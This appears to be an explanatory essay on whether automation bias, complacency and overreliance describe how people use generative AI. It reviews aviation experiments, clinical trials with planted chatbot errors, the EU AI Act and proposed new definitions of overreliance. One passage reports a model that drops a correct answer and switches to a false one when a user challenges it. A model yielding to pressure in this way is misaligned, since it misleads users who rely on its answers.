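# Do automation bias and complacency describe how people use generative AI?

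## What automation bias, complacency and overreliance meant before generative AI

Automation bias, automation complacency and overreliance are terms from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Each describes a way of relying too heavily on an automated system. Researchers developed the terms for alarms, autopilots and decision aids, but writers on generative AI now also apply them to people who accept a chatbot's wrong answer or approve faulty code. Whether the terms still fit is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns their original meanings, which were narrower than everyday usage suggests.

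Accidents made the early research urgent. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Operators can also rely on automation too little. In some paper mills, they rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits the controllers could have brought.

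### The original definitions

Overreliance is the broadest of the three terms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's interactions with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they attribute mostly to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Their definition of misuse does not specify how much reliance is too much. Lee and See restate misuse as relying on automation inappropriately after inadvertently violating a critical assumption, so what counts as appropriate still depends on the situation.

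Automation bias is one of the decision biases that misuse can produce. The term comes from work on pilots by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In a 1998 study of computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied it to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition combines a heuristic, or mental shortcut, with an error that results from it, but the shortcut can occur without the error. A pilot who obeys an alarm without checking the engine instruments takes the same shortcut whether the alarm is correct or false, but makes an error only if it is false. Automation bias is essentially the shortcut of using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and experimenters detect it through the errors it causes.

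Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation calls for and so missing its failures. Researchers usually identify it when people detect malfunctions less well with the automation running than when they do the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Complacency in this literature therefore has more to do with how people divide limited attention than with smugness. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention, and that the two phenomena overlap and should not have been studied separately.

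### Omission and commission errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, divides the errors of automation bias into two types. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it.

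An engine-fire alarm in a cockpit shows where each can arise. The alarm may or may not sound, whether or not the engine is on fire.

| | The alarm sounds | The alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The engine is on fire** | True alarm. The crew shuts the engine down, and rightly. | Missed fire. The crew makes an omission error if it overlooks the fire because no alarm announced it. |
| **The engine is not on fire** | False alarm. The crew makes a commission error if it shuts down a healthy engine without checking the instruments, or against what they show. | Correct silence. The crew has nothing to do. |

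Both types of error require an aid that fails and a person who does not make up for the failure. If the crew hears a false alarm, checks the instruments and leaves the engine running, the alarm has failed but nobody has made a commission error.

The alarm in the table has only two states, so it is simpler than most real aids. An aid that recommends actions can detect a real fire but name the wrong engine, and a crew that follows it makes a commission error even though a fault exists. Skitka and Mosier count both omission and commission errors as automation bias, whereas Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and treat missing advice as a separate kind of failure. Omission errors overlap with complacency, which means failing to monitor, because a crew that overlooks an unannounced fire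 has also failed to monitor.

### The classic experiment

Skitka's first experiment shows how researchers counted these errors. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. One group had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press, while the other had only the map and gauges. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty directions, and told them that every other instrument was 100% accurate.

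The aid did not flag six events. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without the aid missed 0.18, even though any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing. The aided group therefore noticed about 59% of these events and the unaided group 97%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which does not match the mean she reports.) On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, 23% of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

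The aided students did better over the session as a whole, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others. The events they missed and the directives they obeyed still count as overreliance because, in those cases, they had better evidence in front of them and knew it was better.

Skitka concludes that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but the experiment does not fully support this because the comparison group had no helper, human or machine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. At least some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general weakness in how people take advice.

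Simple remedies did little. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka had some work in pairs, told some that they must verify every directive, and added the word "Verify" to the directives shown to others. None of these measures reduced omission or commission errors. Teaching students about both kinds of error by name did lower commission errors, to 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but didn't reduce omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey go further and conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though training in Skitka's experiment did reduce one of the two kinds of error by about a third.

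### Trust is not reliance

Many of Skitka's students followed the aid against gauges that they knew to be right, even though students on average underestimated its reliability. When she asked them afterwards how reliable it had been, they guessed on average that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives had been correct. The true figure was 94% for both. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of both kinds.

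Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour. Applied to AI, it means letting an output determine what one does or concludes. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Beliefs about a system influence trust, which influences the intention to rely on the system, but circumstances can prevent people from acting on that intention. An operator may trust an autopilot but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

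A busy person may also rely on a system that he does not much trust, because the alternative is more work. The trust or scepticism that people report in a survey is therefore weak evidence of whether they overrely on a system. Lee and See use a separate term, overtrust, for trust that exceeds what the system can do. They also caution that reliance is usually a matter of degree, and that they treat it as all-or-nothing only to keep the discussion manageable. That simplification is harder to maintain when a person can accept half of an answer.

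### Five assumptions behind the experiment

Skitka could call a response an error because the task had five features. The aid gave a single message about a single event. The message was right or wrong as a whole. The experimenters knew which it was, since they had programmed the events. Participants had independent evidence, because the gauges and the map were on the same screen as the aid. They could check that evidence at a glance.

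The verdict is weaker if any of these five conditions is missing. If nobody knows the right answer, nobody can count the errors. If there is no independent evidence, the person has nothing to consult instead of the aid. If checking takes an hour, skipping it may be sensible even if that leads to an occasional mistake. When all five conditions hold, there is little doubt about how much reliance is too much. The student should have gone with the gauges whenever they disagreed with the aid.

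Checking a gauge took little effort, but participants had to look away from the joystick task to do it. Parasuraman and Manzey identify this kind of competition between tasks as the condition for complacency. The classic result is best read as a finding about people who could easily have checked any one event but could not comfortably watch all of them.

Dratsch and colleagues applied much the same design to medicine in a study of mammogram reading. Sánchez reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms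 that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, even very experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong. These are commission errors in Skitka's sense, because every reader had the contrary evidence, the mammogram itself, on the screen.

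The differences compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, so they include any help the correct suggestions gave as well as the harm the wrong ones did. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The study is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

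It also departs a little from the fifth assumption. Every reader could see the image, but judging whether a suggested category was right took skill, and the inexperienced readers had less of it, so checking was harder for them. That would fit the pattern in the table, but so would the simpler explanation that senior radiologists feel freer to overrule a machine. The accuracy figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

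Omission errors also occur in medicine. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median share that readers caught was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening. The drop is in the same direction as the effect Skitka found with gauges.

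### Where generative AI departs from the classic case

A chatbot's answer, a block of code and an agent's plan each break a different subset of the five assumptions. A chatbot's answer to a medical question may run to several paragraphs and contain a sound diagnosis and a wrong dose. Such an answer is neither right nor wrong as a whole, so an experimenter has to decide how to score a person who accepts it, and its faults may not fit neatly into omissions and commissions. Checking also takes more work. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a flagged region of an image by inspecting it, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided; he presents this as an untested hypothesis. Generated code allows for independent evidence, because a programmer can run it. But code that passes every available test may still fail on an input that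 nobody tried, and looking for that input can take longer than writing the code would have. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, may propose twenty steps towards a goal that several quite different plans would also reach, so there may be no single right plan to compare it with. Some of the evidence also arrives only after the agent has acted.

There are four competing views on what follows from these departures. The first is that the old concepts still apply, because people still act on wrong machine output without checking it and still miss what the machine fails to flag. The second is that overreliance needs a new definition for language models, because the old one assumes a kind of output that these models seldom produce. The third is that reliance should be judged by the effort checking takes, so accepting an unchecked answer is a mistake only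 when checking would have been worth that effort. The fourth and most radical is that generative AI produces a different kind of deference, in which people hand over the reasoning itself as well as the monitoring.

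## The view that the old concepts still apply

The argument that the old concepts still apply starts from their definitions. Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias by what a person does, and their definition doesn't restrict the form of an automated cue. A doctor who adopts the diagnosis in a chatbot's three-paragraph answer without looking at the patient's blood results fits the definition, just as a crew that obeys an engine alarm without looking at the instruments does. Complacency likewise means monitoring a machine too little, whatever the machine produces.

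People who hold this view can treat the five assumptions behind Skitka's experiment as requirements for counting errors. An experimenter can't score a user's decision without knowing the right answer, but the user can fail to check the output whether or not the experimenter knows it.

The usual explanations of automation bias also apply to generative AI. People want to save effort, and they defer to a system they believe is better at the task than they are. Neither explanation depends on alarms, and both could apply more strongly to a chatbot, because a long answer takes more work to check than a gauge, and a system that writes fluently on any subject can seem more expert than an autopilot. Sánchez finds it plausible that fluent, assured language makes the bias more likely, but none of the studies he found tested this directly.

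The term had also spread beyond aviation long before chatbots arrived. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a commentary on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that interprets electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Because this software gives a diagnosis, it is closer to a chatbot than an alarm is. The commentary predicts that clinical language models will cause commission errors too, such as starting antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient who has both HIV and a cryptococcal infection.

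If the old concepts apply, people who receive wrong answers from a language model should do worse than people who receive right ones, even with contrary evidence in front of them. Users should also let more errors through when corrections take more work, and fewer when something draws their attention to doubtful output. Researchers have tested all three predictions, though not always with generative AI.

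### Institutions already assume continuity

Public bodies have mostly assumed that the old concepts still apply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that world leaders requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, includes a passage headed "Automation bias persists with new AI tools". It uses the term in its usual sense and cites the usual causes, which are saving effort and deferring to a system that seems superior.

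The European Union's AI Act uses the term "automation bias" in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The wording does not distinguish between risk scores and generated text.

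According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 of the Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They say outright that the bias is older than large language models and well documented in aviation. Carnat (2024), in *Human, all too human*, applies the term and Article 14 directly to generative models. She argues that purely technical fixes for hallucination, the generation of false statements, could make overreliance worse. The older research makes this plausible, since people who rarely see a system fail have less reason to check it.

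All this shows that the view is widely accepted, but it is weak evidence that the view is correct. The European Commission put the reference to automation bias into its April 2021 draft, before chatbots built on language models came into wide use. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why the Commission included it.

Their analysis also shows that rules about automation bias are hard to enforce. A regulator could rarely prove the bias from a single decision, because a person can approve a wrong output for other reasons. The regulator would also need to know what the right decision was. The explicit duty falls on the provider, who designs the system, but the organisation that uses it, the deployer, controls workload and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do no more than notify users that the bias exists. Skitka's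 experiment suggests that this may not be enough, because her students showed the bias even after being warned that their aid could fail.

### An annotation experiment with 2,784 people

Bengio and colleagues support their claim with an experiment from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a sentence giving the emissions for a particular year and category, "according to the AI". Participants had to say whether the figure was correct.

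The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI system, and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of table. Some suggestions gave the figure for the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, some contained a mistyped number, and some did not follow the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Beck and colleagues scored only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

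They also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to reject it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, as the effort-saving explanation predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics. The extra work therefore made people more willing to accept suggestions, right or wrong, without making them less accurate overall.

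About 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. This fits the idea that people defer to systems they think highly of, but it is only a correlation, since the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

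Two other manipulations had no clear effect. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy, and three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful afterwards. The second result does not quite fit the older theory, in which experience of a system's failures should lower trust and so reduce reliance. Some people may not have noticed the early errors, and so had no reason to trust the system less.

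The experiment is large and careful, but it is poor evidence about generative AI. The aid offered a single value that was either right or wrong, the researchers knew the answer, and participants could check the value against a table on the same screen. Skitka's experiment had similar conditions, except that its participants also had to operate a joystick and had less time to look. The result shows that people treat a suggestion labelled as AI much as they treated older aids, in a task that resembles the older tasks.

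Some of the accepted errors probably had little to do with deference. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the definitions to catch. One table's suggestion was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Rejecting a correct suggestion is not automation bias. Participants seem to have been confused about the rules, and the same confusion could explain many of the errors they accepted. A group that extracted the figures without any suggestions would have helped to separate confusion from deference.

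### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

A better test of the view gives people the actual output of a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

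The trial's ClinicalTrials.gov entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and states that trained doctors should be able to identify them. It also specifies the difference between the two groups' scores as the measure of automation bias.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the answers against a rubric covering the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. This method raises problems when an answer is partly right.

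| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| **Accuracy of the leading diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which neither group received planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw difference of 11.6 points in the reasoning score comes entirely from the other three, where it would be about 23 points. If the cases were also equally hard, participants would have scored roughly 62% with wrong advice and 85% with sound advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for physicians, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

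This trial is the most direct evidence so far that the old concepts still apply. The physicians had been trained to evaluate a language model's diagnostic recommendations and could choose whether to consult them, yet errors in the recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had it, but the result agrees with the older finding that training and instructions are weak protection.

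A smaller simulation supports the same conclusion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases, with risk estimates from a language model. The more advanced residents had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, but with only 20 residents, the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, more experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions better.

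### What the missing unaided group would show

The main weakness of Qazi's trial is that no physicians worked without ChatGPT. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), lists only two planned groups, both with access to it. Compared with the others, the physicians who received wrong advice therefore both had something misleading to read and lacked good advice.

A little algebra makes this clear. Let *G* be the average score on the three altered cases with good advice, *B* the score with bad advice and *U* the score that physicians would have reached unaided. The trial measures the gap *G* − *B*, which has two parts:

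*G* − *B* = (*G* − *U*) + (*U* − *B*)

The first part is the benefit of good advice, and the second is the harm from bad advice. In the trial, *G* was about 85% and *B* was about 62%, which is compatible with very different values of *U*. If unaided physicians would have scored 85%, the whole gap is harm from the bad advice. If they would have scored 62%, the bad advice did no harm, and the whole gap is the benefit of the good advice.

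An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests that the benefit of good advice can be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training completed the study. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. We can't use 42.6% as *U* in the equation, because the earlier trial may have used harder cases or stricter marking. But the result makes it quite possible that physicians who received wrong advice in Qazi's trial did no worse than they would have alone.

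In the earlier trial, the language model alone also outscored the physicians who could consult it, by 11.5 points. Those physicians seem to have relied on it too little on balance. Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse, so the older vocabulary covers it too. A doctor can rely on a model too much in one case and too little in the next, and an average score doesn't show in which cases each happened.

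Defenders of continuity can reply that automation bias never required people to do worse than they would have alone. Skitka counted a commission error whenever a student followed a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, regardless of the student's performance over the whole session. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it requires evidence that the physicians took their wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT, since doctors can reach the same wrong answer by themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's suggestions with an unaided group. Physicians' leading diagnoses matched the AI's incorrect suggestions in 55.8% of cases when they could see the suggestions and 38.8% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

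Because Qazi and colleagues randomised the errors, chance agreement of this kind cannot easily explain the gap between their groups. The advice clearly influenced the answers, but the scores do not separate the effect of not checking from the effect of checking and missing the error.

### A warning light for advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in the follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could again consult or ignore. This time both groups received deliberate errors in three of the cases.

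One group also received a nudge with two parts. The first was a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. To produce the rating, the researchers averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

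The older account of automation bias would predict this result. If people miss errors because they spread limited attention too thinly, a signal that shows them where to look should help. The result also contrasts with Skitka's second experiment, in which adding the word "Verify" to the aid's directives had no effect. That prompt didn't indicate which directives were wrong, whereas the traffic light could mark the doubtful cases.

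That difference also makes the result harder to interpret. Physicians who saw a red light may have gone back to the case notes and reasoned more carefully, as the researchers hoped. But physicians who simply discarded every recommendation with a red light would also have scored higher, without thinking any more about the patient. They would just have relied on a different automated aid. A useful further test would show some physicians a green light beside a wrong recommendation and see whether they caught the error. It would also test the nudge's two components separately, because the trial does not show whether the benchmark figure had any effect.

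The confidence interval includes a gain of just over one point. Comparing the 7.6-point gain with the 14-point gap in the first trial also doesn't show that the nudge removes half of the bias. The first trial compared sound advice with flawed advice, while both groups in the second trial received flawed advice. The trials also used different versions of ChatGPT.

### The PreA chatbot in two hospitals

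All these experiments used exercises. The strongest apparent evidence against the continuity view comes from a trial in ordinary clinical work, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients at two hospitals in western China before they saw a specialist. It then wrote the specialist a referral report with each patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

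The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists from 24 medical disciplines. Two-thirds of the patients used the chatbot, either alone or with help from staff. For the other third, the specialist received a report with only the patient's age and sex. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot without help and 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it.

Tao and colleagues were concerned that specialists might copy the chatbot's assessments, so they compared the notes that the specialists wrote afterwards. If specialists were adopting the reports wholesale, their notes on patients with a chatbot report should differ systematically from their notes on other patients. A classifier, a statistical model that sorts items into groups, could barely tell the two sets apart. Its F1 score, which combines how complete and how precise the sorting was, was 0.57,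 which Tao and colleagues describe as close to random. They also found no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call the result compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

It is evidence that the chatbot did not make the notes recognisably different, but it provides little evidence about whether specialists caught the chatbot's errors. Tao and colleagues planted no errors in the reports, so they could not track what specialists did with a known set of mistakes. If most reports proposed what the specialist would have written anyway, a specialist who copied every report would still produce ordinary-looking notes. Notes containing a copied mistake would be too rare to make the two sets look different overall.

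A second comparison leaves the same uncertainty. In a blinded review, the chatbot's reports agreed substantially with the specialists' notes for 65.8% of histories, 66.7% of diagnoses and 70.7% of test recommendations. The reports and notes disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had left the relevant part of the notes blank. Agreement could be high because the chatbot and the specialists were both usually right, or because the specialists usually went along with the chatbot.

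Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence the specialists. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated the chatbot as useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. The specialists spent an average of about 15 seconds reading each report. An experienced specialist may be able to spot an implausible diagnosis in that time, but cannot verify a patient's history, which would require asking the patient again.

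The shorter consultations matter for the same reason. Specialists may have saved time by not repeating questions the chatbot had already asked, which is sensible when the chatbot's history is complete. But if the chatbot had failed to ask about chest pain and the specialist did not ask either, the result would be a classic omission error, and the specialist's note would look the same as one for a patient without chest pain.

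## The view that overreliance must be redefined for language models

Researchers commonly define overreliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or delegating a decision to the system when one should not. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, still gives this as the typical definition. Its example is a doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

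Applying the first half of this definition requires knowing that the output was wrong. The second half requires deciding when delegation is acceptable, and the definition includes no guidance on that. Experimenters have mostly used the first half because they can count accepted errors. Those who want to redefine overreliance argue that language models have made even this half hard to apply.

### Microsoft's syntheses

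Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) reviewed about 60 papers for Microsoft in *Overreliance on AI*. They wrote that overreliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs, which is the first half of the common definition.

Two years later, a second Microsoft review, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, covered about 50 papers and questioned that approach. Most earlier studies assumed, as Skitka's experiment did, that the right answer is known and that output is right or wrong as a whole. The review warns that both assumptions may fail for generative AI.

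Passi and colleagues also explain why users find such output hard to check. The same prompt can produce different answers, so asking again may add confusion. Asking the model whether it is sure can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In their example, a model correctly locates the Taj Mahal, but when challenged it apologises and changes its answer to Australia. Users may also take the length, fluency and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate. These observations come from models of 2024 or earlier, and newer models may make such mistakes less often.

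The synthesis is inconsistent about what should replace the old definition. It opens by defining appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, then calls that standard ineffective for generative AI. It also defines overreliance partly by its cause, with users accepting wrong outputs because they underestimate themselves or overestimate the system. An office worker who knows that a summary may be wrong but has no time to read the original has made neither misjudgment. Microsoft elsewhere calls this rushed overreliance, as distinct from naive overreliance, in which people mistake intelligent-sounding answers for intelligent ones, and forced overreliance, in which they could not check the answers even if they wanted to.

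Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues' *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (2025), a later guide for product teams, widens the definition again. Its online version, Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, includes accepting "incorrect or incomplete" outputs and names system design that hides errors as the typical cause of overreliance. Including incomplete outputs matters because a contract summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a clause that will cost the reader money. But every summary leaves something out, so applying this definition requires deciding which omissions count.

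### Why the older measures fail

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025, revised 2026), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues propose a more thorough change. In a typical older experiment, a person received advice from an AI system, and researchers recorded whether the person's final answer matched the advice or had moved towards it. Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why this method fails for language models.

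One argument for redefining overreliance is that people use language models interactively. They ask, revise and ask again, so there may be no single moment at which they accept or reject advice. The model can also influence them in ways other than making recommendations. Someone considering a career change may reject every job a chatbot suggests but still adopt the assumption in its answers that salary matters most.

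Another reason to redefine overreliance is that a language model's output is complex text, and people can accept some of it and reject the rest. A model asked to choose between two options may argue for both or decline to choose. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who agrees with the model's argument but does not follow its recommendation has relied on it. A researcher who records only the final choice would have to conclude that the user has not.

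Finally, the models are general-purpose. The same chatbot finds facts, writes code and advises on relationships, and success means something different in each case. Relationship advice often has no benchmark of correctness.

Interactive use and complex text mainly make it hard to tell whether, and how much, a person relied on the model. Redefining overreliance can't help with that, but it can help with the problem created by the variety of uses, which is that it's hard to tell whether relying on the model was a mistake.

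Other researchers describe similar difficulties. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice decisions with a correct option, and tries to extend the concept of overreliance to open-ended writing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the field's concepts and metrics as fragmented and calls for new metrics for generative AI. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) departs furthest from the earlier concept, because it treats reliance as a set of behaviours with different consequences for learning instead of an amount that should match the system's accuracy.

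### A definition based on outcomes

Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by the outcome of the interaction rather than by whether the output is correct. Their definitions for a given task are as follows.

| | The user achieves the desired outcome | The user does not achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user relies on the model** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user does not rely on the model** | No term given | Underreliance, if only relying on the model would have achieved the outcome; otherwise no term given |

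On this view, overreliance is "relying on the LLM and not achieving the desired outcome". The outcome can be correct information, satisfactory code or a satisfactory piece of writing. It also holds that researchers must measure the outcome at a suitable time, which is immediately for a factual question but perhaps weeks later for advice or a plan.

Redefining overreliance this way has advantages. Researchers do not have to mark every sentence of a long answer as true or false. If a chatbot's itinerary gives the wrong opening time for a museum the traveller never meant to visit, the error does not matter. A programmer who keeps the correct half of a block of generated code, rewrites the rest and ends up with a working program has relied on the model well, but a researcher who scored the whole output as wrong would record that she had accepted a faulty answer.

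But the definition assumes we know whether the user relied on the model, which is hard to establish when use is interactive and the text is complex. Whether an act counts as overreliance also depends on when the researcher measures the outcome. For example, a person who takes a chatbot's advice to confront her manager may be satisfied the next day but out of work a month later.

### A lucky lawyer, an unlucky traveller and a hopeless bid

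The more serious difficulty is that outcomes depend on things other than how a person used the model. Three invented cases show this.

A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and files the list without opening any of them. Every precedent turns out to be real and relevant, and he wins. Under the outcome definition, he relied on the chatbot appropriately. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves cite lawyers who unknowingly filed a brief with six non-existent cases that a language model had generated. The lawyer in this example may have behaved exactly as they did, and he avoids being classed as overreliant only because his chatbot happened to produce real cases.

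A traveller asks a chatbot how to get to the airport, and it recommends the train. She checks the timetable and the service notices, which show the train running normally. A signal fault then stops the train, and she misses her flight. She overrelied by the outcome definition, although it is hard to see what else she should have checked.

A charity uses a chatbot to draft a bid to a fund that has already spent its budget, though no applicant knows this. No bid could have succeeded, but the charity still overrelied, because it used the model and did not get the money. If its staff had written the bid themselves, they would not have underrelied, because relying on the model would not have helped.

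The charity's case shows that the definition of underreliance requires that the other choice would have worked, but the definition of overreliance does not. The definition of overreliance could easily include a matching condition, so that a person overrelies only if she relies on the model, fails and would have succeeded without it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier definition of this kind, in which the suggestion is wrong and the person "would have made a better choice on their own".

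Under the revised definition, the charity did not overrely on the model, but the traveller still did if she would otherwise have taken a bus that arrived on time. The revision does not change how the lawyer, who succeeded, is classified. It also requires researchers to know how people would have done without the model, and Qazi's trial of physicians lacks that information.

### Standards fixed before the outcome

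*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already described the problem of luck. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI system makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is appropriate only when the recommendation proves correct, a banker who follows the advice both times relies appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she could not have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues look at whether the user achieved her goal rather than whether the recommendation was correct, but the objection from luck applies to both standards.

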